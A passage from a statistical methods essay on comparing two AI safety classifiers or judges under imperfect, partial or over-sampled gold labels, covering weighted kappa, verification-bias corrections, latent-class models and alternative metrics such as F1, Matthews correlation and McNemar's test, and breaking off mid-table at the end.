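If X and Y err independently except for the mistakes Y shares with the annotators, they disagree on about 1,055 of the 10,000 items. Correcting the human labels on those items gives a kappa of 0.246 for X and 0.191 for Y, close to the true values of 0.250 and 0.193. The remaining error comes from wrong labels on items where the classifiers agree, which still affect prevalence and therefore kappa.

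Checking only the items on which one classifier disagrees with the labels is much riskier. If Y's developer did this, the adjudicator would never see the 70 harmless items that both Y and the annotators called harmful, or the 10 harmful ones that both missed. Y's apparent sensitivity would rise from 0.794 to 0.938, further from its true value of 0.80, and its kappa would be 0.343, compared with 0.208 for X. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* describes this kind of "discrepant testing" as a source of bias.

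*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful approach. When a new test disagreed with the comparison test, an independent laboratory retested the sample with a third method, without knowing the earlier results. The researchers reported the retest results separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged. In a safety comparison, the adjudicator should likewise not see the classifiers' verdicts or the original label.

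Adjudication doesn't help if the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as one of the classifiers. A language model from the same family as one of the classifiers would therefore be a poor adjudicator.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the annotators' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the classifier's, the evaluator can calculate the classifier's true sensitivity. Let h be the share of all items that the classifier flags and the annotators label harmful, and let e be the share of harmless items that the annotators wrongly mark as harmful. Then

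true sensitivity = (h − eQ) / (p* − e)

The share of harmful items that the annotators miss doesn't appear in this formula, though it does affect the corrected prevalence and kappa. For the two judges, the results depend heavily on e:

| Harmless items wrongly marked | Judge A's sensitivity | Judge B's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| 1% | 0.836 | 0.628 |
| 2% | 0.938 | 0.709 |
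| 3% | 1.078 | 0.821 |

A sensitivity of 1.078 is impossible, so either the true e is below 3%, the errors aren't independent, or chance has distorted the counts. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of harmless items and catch 90% of harmful ones, the corrected Cohen's kappas are 0.427 for A and 0.469 for B, so B still scores higher.

A small error in e distorts the correction more when harm is rarer. In the example with 1% prevalence, the correct e of 1% gives X's true sensitivity, 0.90. Assuming 0.5% gives 0.60, and assuming 1.5% gives 1.98, which is impossible. To measure an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, experts would have to relabel about 1,500 randomly chosen harmless items, and their own labels would have to be nearly perfect.

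Corrections for label errors are unreliable when a classifier shares those errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several correction methods, and all of them performed poorly when the errors of the test (here, the classifier) and the reference (the human labels) were dependent. This is expected from the methods' assumptions, but it means the methods fail when the labels most favour the wrong classifier.

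### Latent-class models

A latent-class model treats the true label as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes/no answers. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to estimate prevalence and each rater's two error rates. Two raters provide only three independent shares, too few to estimate the five unknowns.

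Walter and Irwig used this method on the three radiologists. A computer can start with the majority vote and calculate each radiologist's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each X-ray shows thickening, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The radiologists missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of cases when judged against the majority vote, which includes their own readings. The model's estimates of these rates were higher, at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, but had standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

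Islam and colleagues published three kappas, which allow a similar rough calculation. Suppose half the responses are unsafe, each rater labels half of all responses unsafe, and the raters' errors are independent. The kappa between two raters is then the product of their J values, and the three kappas imply that the first annotator is right about 92% of the time, the second about 85% and the Claude judge about 90%. Under these assumptions, the judge agrees more with the first annotator than with the second because the first is more accurate.

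The independence assumption matters a great deal. Walter and Irwig warn that a rater may seem less skilled only because the others make the same mistakes. A latent-class model fitted to the annotators' labels and the verdicts of X and Y would wrongly estimate a sensitivity of about 0.51 for X and 0.89 for Y. It would also conclude that only 12% of the "harmful" labels were wrong, when 52% are. The model would fit the counts almost perfectly, so the evaluator would have no warning of these errors.

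With four or more raters, the evaluator can test how well the model fits, and some models allow the raters' errors to depend on each other. However, adding raters spreads the items over more patterns of labels. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) applied latent-class models to five tests for a gut infection in 623 patients and cautioned that sparse data can be a problem. Five raters giving yes-or-no labels can produce 32 patterns, and a safety test set may have only a few dozen harmful items spread across them.

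The raters must also be judging the same thing. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* calls this an important assumption of latent-class models. If two classifiers apply a stricter policy than the human annotators, the model may treat the stricter policy as the truth and count the humans' more lenient labels as misses.

### Scoring against each annotator

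An evaluator can also skip the majority vote and calculate the difference between the two weighted kappas separately for each annotator. If the same classifier has the higher kappa with every annotator, the result doesn't depend on whose labels are used. If the better classifier varies by annotator, the annotators may be applying different policies or cut-offs, and whoever is responsible for the policy should decide which one is right. This method doesn't detect mistakes that all the annotators share with one classifier.

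Annotators make mistakes, so even a perfect classifier would score below 1 against a single annotator. In the Bengali study, its kappa against each annotator would be only about 0.77 if the two annotators were equally accurate and half the responses were unsafe. A classifier can therefore agree with one annotator more than the other annotator does and still not be close to perfect.

A majority vote can also conflict with the evaluator's own weights. Suppose one annotator in three calls an item harmful, and a miss is as bad as five false alarms. By the majority label, flagging the item is an error. But the average loss across the three annotators, measured in false alarms, is 2/3 for flagging the item and 5/3 for letting it through. If the votes reflect real uncertainty about harm, flagging is the better decision. To keep minority votes in the comparison, the evaluator can calculate expected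 loss against each annotator's labels and average the results.

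## What if only some items were labelled, or harmful ones were over-sampled?

The methods so far assume a random sample of traffic in which every item has a gold label. Because harmful items are scarce and labels are expensive, evaluators often add harmful items or label only part of the sample. The labelled items then differ from the traffic in their mix of harm and verdicts, so a kappa computed from their raw counts is wrong for the traffic.

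### Test sets with extra harmful items

Collot and colleagues consider a test set that is half harmful and half harmless ideal for testing judges, though hard to obtain. The evaluator chooses the harmful share, so it isn't an estimate of prevalence and shouldn't go into the formula for κ(c). An evaluator who used it there could pick the wrong judge, since A has the higher Cohen's kappa when half the items are harmful, but B does when only 1% are.

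Medical researchers call this a case-control design, because they test one sample of people who have the disease and another of people who don't. *Approximate confidence intervals for the weighted kappa coefficient* (Roldán-Nofuentes and Amro, 2017) covers intervals and sample sizes for one test in this design. Sensitivity comes from the sample with the disease and specificity from the other. Bloch's 1997 method for comparing two tests has a case-control version. The prevalence must come from elsewhere, such as a random sample of traffic labelled under the same policy.

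A balanced set isn't always the best use of labels. The table shows the interval for A's Cohen's kappa minus B's at 1% prevalence, for different ways of dividing 1,000 labels. These intervals hold if the judges err independently and the evaluator knows the prevalence exactly.

| Harmful items | Harmless items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | −0.110 to 0.044 |
| 83 | 917 | −0.070 to 0.005 |
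| 200 | 800 | −0.067 to 0.001 |
| 500 | 500 | −0.072 to 0.006 |

Increasing the number of harmful items from 10 to 83 halves the width of the interval, but increasing it from 200 to 500 widens it again. When harm is rare, kappa depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which can be estimated only from the harmless items. For Youden's J, which Collot and colleagues use, an even split between harmful and harmless items is close to the best.

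Uncertainty about the prevalence also widens the interval. Suppose the evaluator uses the set with 200 harmful items and estimates the prevalence from a separate random sample of 2,000 messages, 20 of them harmful. The margin of error for A's kappa of 0.077 then grows from 0.016 to 0.034. The margin for the difference between the two judges' kappas grows only from 0.034 to 0.035, because an error in the prevalence moves both in the same direction. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty by resampling the harmful and harmless items separately and drawing a new prevalence each time.

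The extra harmful items also have to come from a source that doesn't favour either classifier. If an evaluator found 100 more harmful items by searching the items A had flagged, A would be credited with catching all 100. Its sensitivity would rise from 0.759 to 0.891, while B's would stay near 0.57 if the two classifiers erred independently.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, has a representative sample of 1,227 messages. Only 40 usable messages in that sample required memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers added 364 more such messages. They use the added messages for comparisons that need many of these cases, but calculate all rates for the traffic from the representative sample alone.

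### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the evaluator knows each item's probability of selection, weighting can correct for over-sampling without an outside estimate of prevalence. An item with selection probability π counts as 1/π items. Suppose a keyword filter marks a tenth of traffic as risky, and the evaluator labels half of that part and one in 50 of the rest. Each labelled item from the risky part then counts as 2 items, and each one from the rest counts as 50. Adding up the weights in each of the eight cells gives an estimated table for all traffic, from which the evaluator can calculate p, Q and κ(c) as usual.

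The standard error has to account for the separate samples. For each part of the traffic, the evaluator divides the variance of φ_A − φ_B among its labelled items by the number of labels, then multiplies by the square of that part's share of traffic. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these results. Each harmful item from the lightly sampled part counts as 50, so a few of them can make the estimate very unstable.

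Choosing the probabilities well can save many labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides items into groups and, within each group, samples more often the items that the classifier seems more likely to have got wrong. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the classifier misclassified 1% of items. With 100 labels, the mean squared error of the estimated error rate was about a ninth of that from random sampling.

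The grouping also protects against a poor guess about where the errors are. On a breast-cancer dataset, favouring suspected errors without grouping was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but with grouping it was 1.65 times as efficient. For two safety classifiers, it would make sense to favour items on which they disagree or whose scores are close to a cut-off.

### Verification bias

Many evaluators don't plan their labelling like this. Moderators label what a classifier flags because they have to review it anyway, and they check little else. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example that applies directly to a classifier. The classifier has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 items are harmful. Reviewers label every flagged item but only 10% of the others.

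| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 80 | 2 |
| Labelled harmless | 90 | 81 |
| Not labelled | 0 | 747 |

If the evaluator discards the unlabelled items, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. Cohen's kappa comes out at 0.35 instead of 0.53. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias. Precision is still correct, because reviewers labelled all the flagged items.

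Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. The classifier passed 830 items, and the 83 that were labelled represent all of them, so the two misses become 20 and the 81 correct passes become 810. This restores the true sensitivity and specificity. Giving each of the 83 items a weight of 10 has the same effect.

### Estimating two kappas with missing labels

Roldán-Nofuentes and Regad (2021), in *Comparison of the Average Kappa Coefficients of Two Binary Diagnostic Tests*, extend the correction to two tests. They sort everyone into four groups by the two results and assume that, within each group, people with and without a gold label are equally likely to have the disease. They use the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing labels and re-estimating the kappas. Its final answer has a simple form:

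estimated harmful items in a group = all items in the group × (labelled harmful items / all labelled items in the group)

Their example is a study of Alzheimer's disease in which 149 of 588 people had a full clinical assessment, the gold standard.

| New test | Standard test | People | Assessed | Diseased among assessed | Estimated diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 78 | 56 | 31 | 43.2 |
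| + | − | 21 | 15 | 5 | 7.0 |
| − | + | 87 | 22 | 3 | 11.9 |
| − | − | 402 | 56 | 1 | 7.2 |

Among the people assessed, the new test caught 90% of cases and the standard test 85%. After the correction, the new test caught 72% and the standard test 80%, so the standard test did better. The study assessed 15 of the 21 people who were positive only on the new test, but 22 of the 87 who were positive only on the standard test, so it missed more of the cases that only the standard test caught.

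If false positives count as worse than misses, the new test still has the higher average kappa (0.48 versus 0.30) because it has far fewer false positives. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.05 to 0.32. If misses count as worse, the averages are 0.60 and 0.50, and the interval is −0.10 to 0.29.

In simulations by Roldán-Nofuentes and Regad, missing labels made real differences harder to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between average kappas generally required 500 to 1,000 items or more. Their simulated studies always included labels for at least 5% of the items that both tests passed. If an evaluator labels none of those items, the fraction in the formula is 0/0, so the method can't estimate either kappa.

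### When labelling depends on more than the two verdicts

The correction works only if an item's chance of being labelled depends only on the two classifiers' verdicts. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". User reports violate it because people report messages that seem harmful to them.

If the two judges err independently, about 734 of the 1,000 items pass both, including 9 harmful ones. Suppose users report 12 of these 734 items, 6 harmful and 6 harmless, and the evaluator labels only those 12. Because half of the labels are "harmful", the correction would estimate that 367 of the 734 items are harmful, and A's sensitivity would appear to be 0.143 instead of 0.759.

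A third filter can cause the same problem. If a keyword filter selects 50 of the 734 items for labelling and 4 are harmful, the correction estimates 59 unseen harmful items instead of 9. The evaluator can fix this by recording whether the filter selected each item and applying the correction separately to the selected and unselected items, as long as some of the unselected items are labelled too.

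The correction can change the estimate a lot, so the assumption behind it matters. Alonzo describes a study of an ultrasound heart test in which only 78 of 487 patients with chest pain had the definitive examination. The correction lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. The corrected figure could be too low if doctors examined some patients with negative results because they had other signs of heart disease. Without any assumption about the missing results, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

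### Labelling only what either judge flags

Suppose the evaluator runs both judges on the 1,000 items and labels only the items that at least one judge flags. This takes 196 labels if A flags everything that B flags, and 285 if their flags overlap as little as the published totals allow. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls this a "paired screen-positive" design. Medical researchers use it when doing biopsies on people with negative results would be unethical or impractical.

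These labels give the ratio of the two judges' sensitivities, but not either sensitivity itself, because the evaluator doesn't know how many harmful items both judges missed. Both judges faced the same harmful items, so the unknown number of harmful items cancels out and the ratio is 63/47, or 1.34. For the same reason, the ratio of their false-alarm rates is 133/69, or 1.93. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, credit Schatzkin and colleagues with showing that relative measures are still available when only positives get a gold-standard test. The statistician Pepe compares this to case-control studies, which can measure relative risk but not absolute risk.

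If the judges err independently, the 95% intervals are 1.07 to 1.67 for the ratio of sensitivities and 1.46 to 2.54 for the ratio of false-alarm rates. Both intervals are above 1, so A catches more harm and raises more false alarms. But labelling fewer items doesn't reduce the number the classifiers must screen. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* planned for more than 25,500 participants in order to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 80% at a prevalence of 0.8%.

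The difference in the judges' total weighted error can also be calculated, as can the break-even ratio between them. One judge has 64 more false alarms and 16 more hits than the other, so the ratio is 4. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* derives an interval for this ratio of extra false positives to extra true positives, and notes that the ratio applies only to the population sampled. For the two judges, Fieller's method gives an interval of 1.8 to 17 if they err independently.

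The evaluator can also compare each classifier with allowing everything, since that comparison depends only on hits and false alarms. Labels for the flagged items are therefore enough to choose the best of A, B and no classifier, given how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm. They aren't enough to decide whether flagging everything would be better still, because that depends on how much harmful content goes unflagged.

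We can't calculate weighted kappa for either judge, because it depends on how many harmful items both judges missed. If their errors were independent, the judges would together catch 74 harmful items. The next table shows how each judge's sensitivity and kappa would change with the number of harmful items both missed.

| Missed by both | Sensitivity, A and B | κ(0.5), A and B | κ(0.75), A and B |
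|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851, 0.635 | 0.402, 0.445 | 0.539, 0.506 |
| 9 | 0.759, 0.566 | 0.379, 0.416 | 0.492, 0.458 |
| 50 | 0.508, 0.379 | 0.285, 0.309 | 0.329, 0.303 |
| 100 | 0.362, 0.270 | 0.191, 0.215 | 0.199, 0.192 |
| 200 | 0.230, 0.172 | 0.051, 0.093 | 0.046, 0.075 |

At c = 0.75, B overtakes A when about 116 harmful items are unseen. The difference in expected loss is the same in every row.

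Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, can be used to estimate how many harmful items both judges missed. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) applies it to this design. In the simplest version, the estimate is the number caught only by A times the number caught only by B, divided by the number caught by both. This gives 27 × 11/36, or about 8, close to the actual 9. But the method requires the judges to err independently. If there were 40 more harmful messages in a slang that neither judge recognised, the three counts would stay the same and so would the estimate.

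The cervical screening study gave each participant three tests and assumed that those who tested negative on all three had almost no chance of disease, which allowed it to report absolute sensitivities. The same assumption would be risky for safety classifiers, which may miss the same harmful items because they were trained on similar data.

Some services instead send half their traffic to each classifier and label what it flags. The ratios are then valid only if both halves contain the same share of harmful content. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that this assumption fails in medical trials when people at higher risk are more likely to drop out of one group. Similarly, users whose harmful requests are blocked may leave or try again, which would change the mix of messages in that half. Running both classifiers on all the traffic, without acting on the verdicts of the one being tested, avoids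 this problem.

### Adding a random sample of unflagged items

The evaluator can estimate both kappas by also labelling a random sample of the items that neither judge flagged. In the running example with independent errors, they have already labelled 266 items. If they label a random 100 of the other 734, each harmful item they find in that sample represents 7.34 harmful items among the 734.

| Harmful items found in 100 | Estimated missed by both | A's sensitivity | κ(0.5), A and B |
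|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.851 | 0.402, 0.445 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.775 | 0.383, 0.421 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.710 | 0.365, 0.399 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.656 | 0.347, 0.378 |

A's estimated sensitivity changes a lot with each find, but B's lead in Cohen's kappa only shrinks from 0.042 to 0.031. That change is small compared with the standard error of 0.054 from drawing the 1,000 items, so for this comparison 366 labels are almost as good as 1,000. The results are less stable when misses matter more. At c = 1, A's lead falls from 0.228 with no finds to 0.150 with three.

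Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that one or two cases can change a corrected sensitivity substantially. In their example, 40 of 400 patients with negative scans have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 100% if those biopsies find no cancers, 87% if they find one, and 77% if they find two. They also found that labelling a large share of the sample doesn't help if it turns up few misses. In one simulation, 60% of subjects had a gold label but almost no misses were known, and 95% intervals for accuracy across all cut-offs contained the true value only 67% of the time.

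The evaluator needs many more labels when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 10,000 items would contain about 100 harmful ones. If the judges' errors were independent, both would miss about 10 of these, which would be among roughly 7,840 unflagged items. A random sample of 750 unflagged items would contain one of these missed items on average, and none about a third of the time. If the evaluator found none, there could still be as many as about 31 unseen harmful items, and A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.85. To estimate the number of unseen harmful items to within 50%, the evaluator would need to find about 15 of them, which would require a larger sample of traffic and more than 11,000 labels.

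Reviewers can save work by answering fewer questions about each unflagged item. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, answers eight questions about every report its text filter flags, but only one about each report in a large random sample of the rest. The evaluator can also sample more heavily just below the classifiers' cut-offs and weight the results to correct for this, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

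The value of labelling thousands more items depends on the weight given to misses. In the example with 1% prevalence, B's lead in Cohen's kappa is 0.034 if both judges missed nothing and 0.032 if they both missed 31 harmful items. At c = 1, the same 31 misses would reduce A's lead from 0.22 to 0.14.

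## Which other statistics could decide the comparison?

Several alternatives to weighted kappa are better known, but they do not all rank the same judge higher on the judges' test set. The table includes the dummy that flags nothing.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 | Share of verdicts that match the gold label |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0 | Hits relative to misses and false alarms |
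| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 | Share of random-flagging errors avoided |
| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 | undefined | Correlation between verdicts and gold labels |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0 | Gap between the flag rates for harmful and harmless items |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.910 | Agreement beyond an estimate of chance that shrinks when one label dominates |

B leads on four of the six, A leads clearly on J, and the Matthews correlations are practically tied.

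### F1, Matthews correlation and AC1

F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits and all the errors, so correct passes don't enter the formula. The score therefore depends on which class the evaluator calls positive, as Collot and colleagues point out. If "harmless" were the positive class, A's F1 would be 0.911 and B's would be 0.942.

A classifier that flags most prompts can also have a respectable F1. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several safety classifiers on 5,924 prompts, 53% of them jailbreaks. IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless prompts and a classifier from ProtectAI only 9%, yet Granite Guardian had the higher F1, 0.757 to 0.721. It caught far more attacks (95% to 61%), so some services might prefer it. But flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.697, and Granite Guardian's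 F1 alone doesn't show its high false positive rate.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes/no data. It equals J × √(pq / [Q(1 − Q)]), which is also the geometric mean of the two ends of the weighted kappa curve:

Matthews correlation = √[κ(0) × κ(1)]

For Judge A, the correlation is √(0.260 × 0.700) = 0.427. Each classifier's correlation so equals its weighted kappa at some weight, but that weight differs between the two. For A it is the weight that treats a miss as being as bad as 1.64 false alarms, and for B the figure is 1.20. An evaluator who blocks content and has a definite view of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm has no reason to judge the classifiers by different weights.

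AC1 gained users after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to personality-disorder diagnoses of 67 patients. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains why AC1 can be so high for a classifier that does nothing. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), which is actually the probability that two independent raters disagree when each labels a share π of items positive. When positives are rare, this probability is close to zero, so AC1 makes almost no correction for chance agreement.

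For the dummy, π is 0.0415, so AC1 subtracts only 0.080 for chance agreement and comes out at 0.910. Random flagging at Judge A's rate would get 0.676. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which two raters each call 90% of items positive and disagree as often as those rates allow. Their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11. The verbal grades that people attach to a kappa of 0.8, such as "substantial", therefore don't suit an AC1 of 0.8.

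Researchers still use AC1 to check labels. In a second set of 100 answer pairs, Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed on 96, with an AC1 of 0.958, but they agreed that the plain answer was better in only one pair. If the only labels were "better" and "not better", Cohen's kappa would be about 0.3.

### Judges that count how often chatbots misbehave

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is 0.807 for A and 0.746 for B. Their judges serve to compare chatbots, not to block content. If a chatbot's true violation rate is x, the judge on average measures

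(1 − Sp) + J × x

Subtracting one chatbot's measured rate from another's removes the first term, so the measured difference is J times the true difference. For true rates of 5% and 15%, Judge A would measure 17.6% and 23.7%, and Judge B would measure 10.0% and 14.9%, so A preserves more of the gap.

Collot and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had five chatbots with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose sensitivity and false-alarm rate were random between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of chatbots correctly. The simulation then used each metric to pick a judge, based on a separate labelled set.

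| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Picking at random would succeed a third of the time. In the paper's table, using accuracy or F1 reduces ranking accuracy two to three times as much as using balanced accuracy does, but the text describes the reduction as 30–50% larger. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes for these results, with 200 responses per chatbot and 800 labelled examples in one place and 2,000 of each in another.

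Balanced accuracy still performed best when Collot and colleagues varied the sample sizes, and it had the smallest loss at every prevalence they tried. Accuracy's loss more than doubled when the share of violations in the labelled set fell from about half to below 5%. Beyond one or two thousand labels, adding more helped little with any metric.

Most of the simulated judges were very poor. Because both rates were drawn at random, half of the judges flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones. A metric that ranks such judges low will do well in the simulation, but in practice the choice is usually between judges like A and B, which both beat chance comfortably. Collot and colleagues rejected Cohen's kappa by argument and didn't simulate it or the Matthews correlation, so the experiment provides no evidence on how often either would have picked the best judge.

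That last omission matters because a judge with a higher J can also produce noisier measurements. The random error in a measured violation rate depends on Q(1 − Q), where Q is the share of responses flagged, and A flags more than B. The chance of ranking two similar chatbots correctly depends on J divided by √[Q(1 − Q)], which is proportional to the Matthews correlation. If both chatbots have violation rates near 8.3%, A needs about 5.5 times as many responses as a perfect judge to detect a given difference, and B needs about 5.6 times as many, so A's large lead in J gives it almost no advantage here.

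Which judge is better for this purpose also depends on the chatbots' violation rate. B needs fewer responses than A when the rate is below about 7%, and about 10% fewer when it is 1%. At a rate of 30%, A needs 18% fewer than B. The simulated chatbots had an average rate of about 25%, where a high J helps most.

The Matthews correlation also limits how much a judge can help when researchers combine its verdicts with human labels to estimate the violation rate. Even unlimited verdicts reduce the variance of that estimate by at most the square of the correlation, which is about 18% for either judge. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that such methods need a high correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

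The case for J is stronger when responses are plentiful and sampling noise is small. The main danger is then that the judge's error rates differ between chatbots, for example because it is more lenient toward models from its own family. If A's false-alarm rate were 2.5 percentage points higher for one chatbot than for another, this would look like a true difference of about 3.7 points at a violation rate of 8.3%. The same bias in B would look like 4.7 points, because B shrinks true differences more. Collot and colleagues assume that error rates are the same for every chatbot, and no single score from a pooled test set can confirm that.

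### What Youden's J implies for blocking content

A service that blocks content needs to weigh the harm it lets through against the users it wrongly stops. Since κ(1 − p) = J, choosing a classifier by J treats one miss as equal to q/p false alarms. That ratio is 11 at 8.3% prevalence and 99 at 1%.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that no decision-maker's view of the two errors would change with prevalence in this way. A cancer doctor would not consider a missed lung tumour less serious in men just because lung cancer is more common among them. Youden described the index as treating both errors as equally undesirable, but Smits shows that this holds only when half the population has the disease.

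Smits illustrates the problem by comparing three cut-offs for one test in two groups of 120 people. Each cut-off has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but 25% of the first group and 75% of the second have the disease. When false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, weighted kappa is highest at the strictest cut-off in the first group and at the middle one in the second. J is highest at the middle cut-off in both groups.

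When harm is rare, ranking the two judges by J gives the wrong answer over a wide range of relative weights for misses and false alarms. At 1% prevalence, A has the lower expected loss only if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. A service that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose B, even though J is higher for A.

The implied weight can be reasonable. Smits accepts the Youden index (J) for screening in a low-prevalence population, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. A ratio of 99 to 1 could suit a classifier whose flags only trigger a second, more accurate check. But the evaluator should choose that ratio deliberately. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, which recommends J, calls the relative importance of the two errors a clinical decision rather than a statistical one.

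### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare the accuracy of two classifiers on the same items. It ignores every item on which both are right or both are wrong. If the classifiers are equally accurate, the remaining items should split about evenly between those that only A gets right and those that only B gets right. The test statistic is

z = (only B right − only A right) / √(only B right + only A right)

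With few such items, an exact version uses the binomial distribution, as for a series of coin tosses.

B is right on 48 more items than A, so the numerator of z in McNemar's test is 48 however much their errors overlap. With the smallest overlap that the published counts allow, only B is right on 153 items and only A on 105 (z = 2.99, p = 0.003). With the largest, the split is 64 to 16 (z = 5.37). B is therefore significantly more accurate than A in every case. But flagging nothing is also significantly more accurate than A, with a split of 133 to 63 (z = 5.0). The test counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, so a classifier can do significantly better on it and still be useless to a safety team.

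A large p-value can be just as misleading. Majhi and colleagues applied the exact test to 30 pairs of classifiers and found a significant difference in every pair except Mamba-130M, a small model they had trained, and Meta's PromptGuard. The test set had 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones. Mamba alone was right on 59 prompts and PromptGuard alone on 81, for a p-value of 0.076.

PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign prompts. Its F1 of 0.984 was no better than the 0.985 from flagging everything. Mamba correctly passed 58 of the benign prompts, which is enough to reconstruct where the two differed:

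| | Only Mamba right | Only PromptGuard right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 1 | 81 |
| Benign prompts | 58 | 0 |
| All prompts | 59 | 81 |

The differences in the first two rows are very large, but they point in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the total. Cohen's kappa clearly separates the models, at 0.47 for Mamba and just below zero for PromptGuard. Majhi and colleagues noticed the problem and warn that the two models aren't interchangeable.

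Cohen's kappa also weights the two kinds of error equally, but testing for a difference in kappa is not the same as McNemar's test. In the malaria study, only the rapid test was correct for 41 people and only microscopy was correct for 24, which gives a p-value of 0.035 with McNemar's test. The difference in kappa had a p-value of about 0.0004. The rapid test made 37 errors and microscopy made 54, but random results at the rapid test's positive rate would have produced 134 errors, compared with 108 at microscopy's rate. Both differences raise the rapid test's kappa relative to microscopy's, though only the difference in actual errors affects patients.

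### Differences in sensitivity and specificity

Running the comparison separately on harmful and harmless items avoids the cancellation. For sensitivity, the evaluator needs only the harmful items that one classifier catches and the other misses:

difference in sensitivity = (s10 − s01) / s

standard error = √[s10 + s01 − (s10 − s01)²/s] / s

Here s is the number of harmful items. The same formulas work for false-alarm rates, with r in place of s throughout. If the two judges err independently, the results are:

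| | Judge A minus Judge B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.193 | 0.052 to 0.334 |
| Specificity | −0.070 | −0.098 to −0.041 |

Both intervals exclude zero even with the smallest possible overlap, so we can firmly conclude that A catches more harm and raises more false alarms, although the difference in Cohen's kappa was unclear. The summary statistics give conflicting results because they combine these two differences in different ways.

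*testCompareR* (Wilson, Roldán-Nofuentes and Henrion, 2024) provides a free R package for comparing two classifiers' sensitivity and specificity. It generally begins with a joint test of whether the classifiers are equal on both rates, and tests each rate separately only if the joint test finds a difference. For the separate tests, it uses McNemar's test on samples of between 100 and 1,000 items, and a Wald test, which divides each difference by its standard error, on smaller and larger ones. With fewer than 100 items and a prevalence below 10%, it skips the joint test. *Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020) describes an earlier program that also tests the two rates jointly. *testCompareR* requires a gold label for every item and treats items as independent, so it doesn't suit partly labelled sets or sets with many rewordings of the same items.

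Published comparisons of safety classifiers often leave these differences out. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan give separate intervals for each classifier's accuracy and macro-F1. Two classifiers built on the same Claude model had similar accuracies, 60.2% and 58%, but one caught 48% of the 128 unsafe actions and the other 21%. If their verdicts were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about 16 to 38 percentage points. Positive correlation would narrow it.

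### The difference in expected loss

Sensitivity and specificity describe the trade-off, but choosing a classifier also requires costs. Let a miss cost k false alarms. On each item, the evaluator subtracts B's loss from A's. The result is −k for a harmful item that only A flags, k for one that only B flags, 1 for a harmless item that only A flags, −1 for one that only B flags, and 0 for everything else. Expected loss is a plain average, so the usual paired method applies without the φ values that kappa needs. For the total over n items,

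standard error = √[k²(s10 + s01) + (r10 + r01) − (total difference)²/n]

The table gives A's total loss minus B's on the 1,000 items, measured in false alarms.

| A miss costs | Difference | 95% interval, independent errors | 95% interval, largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 48 | 19 to 77 | 31 to 65 |
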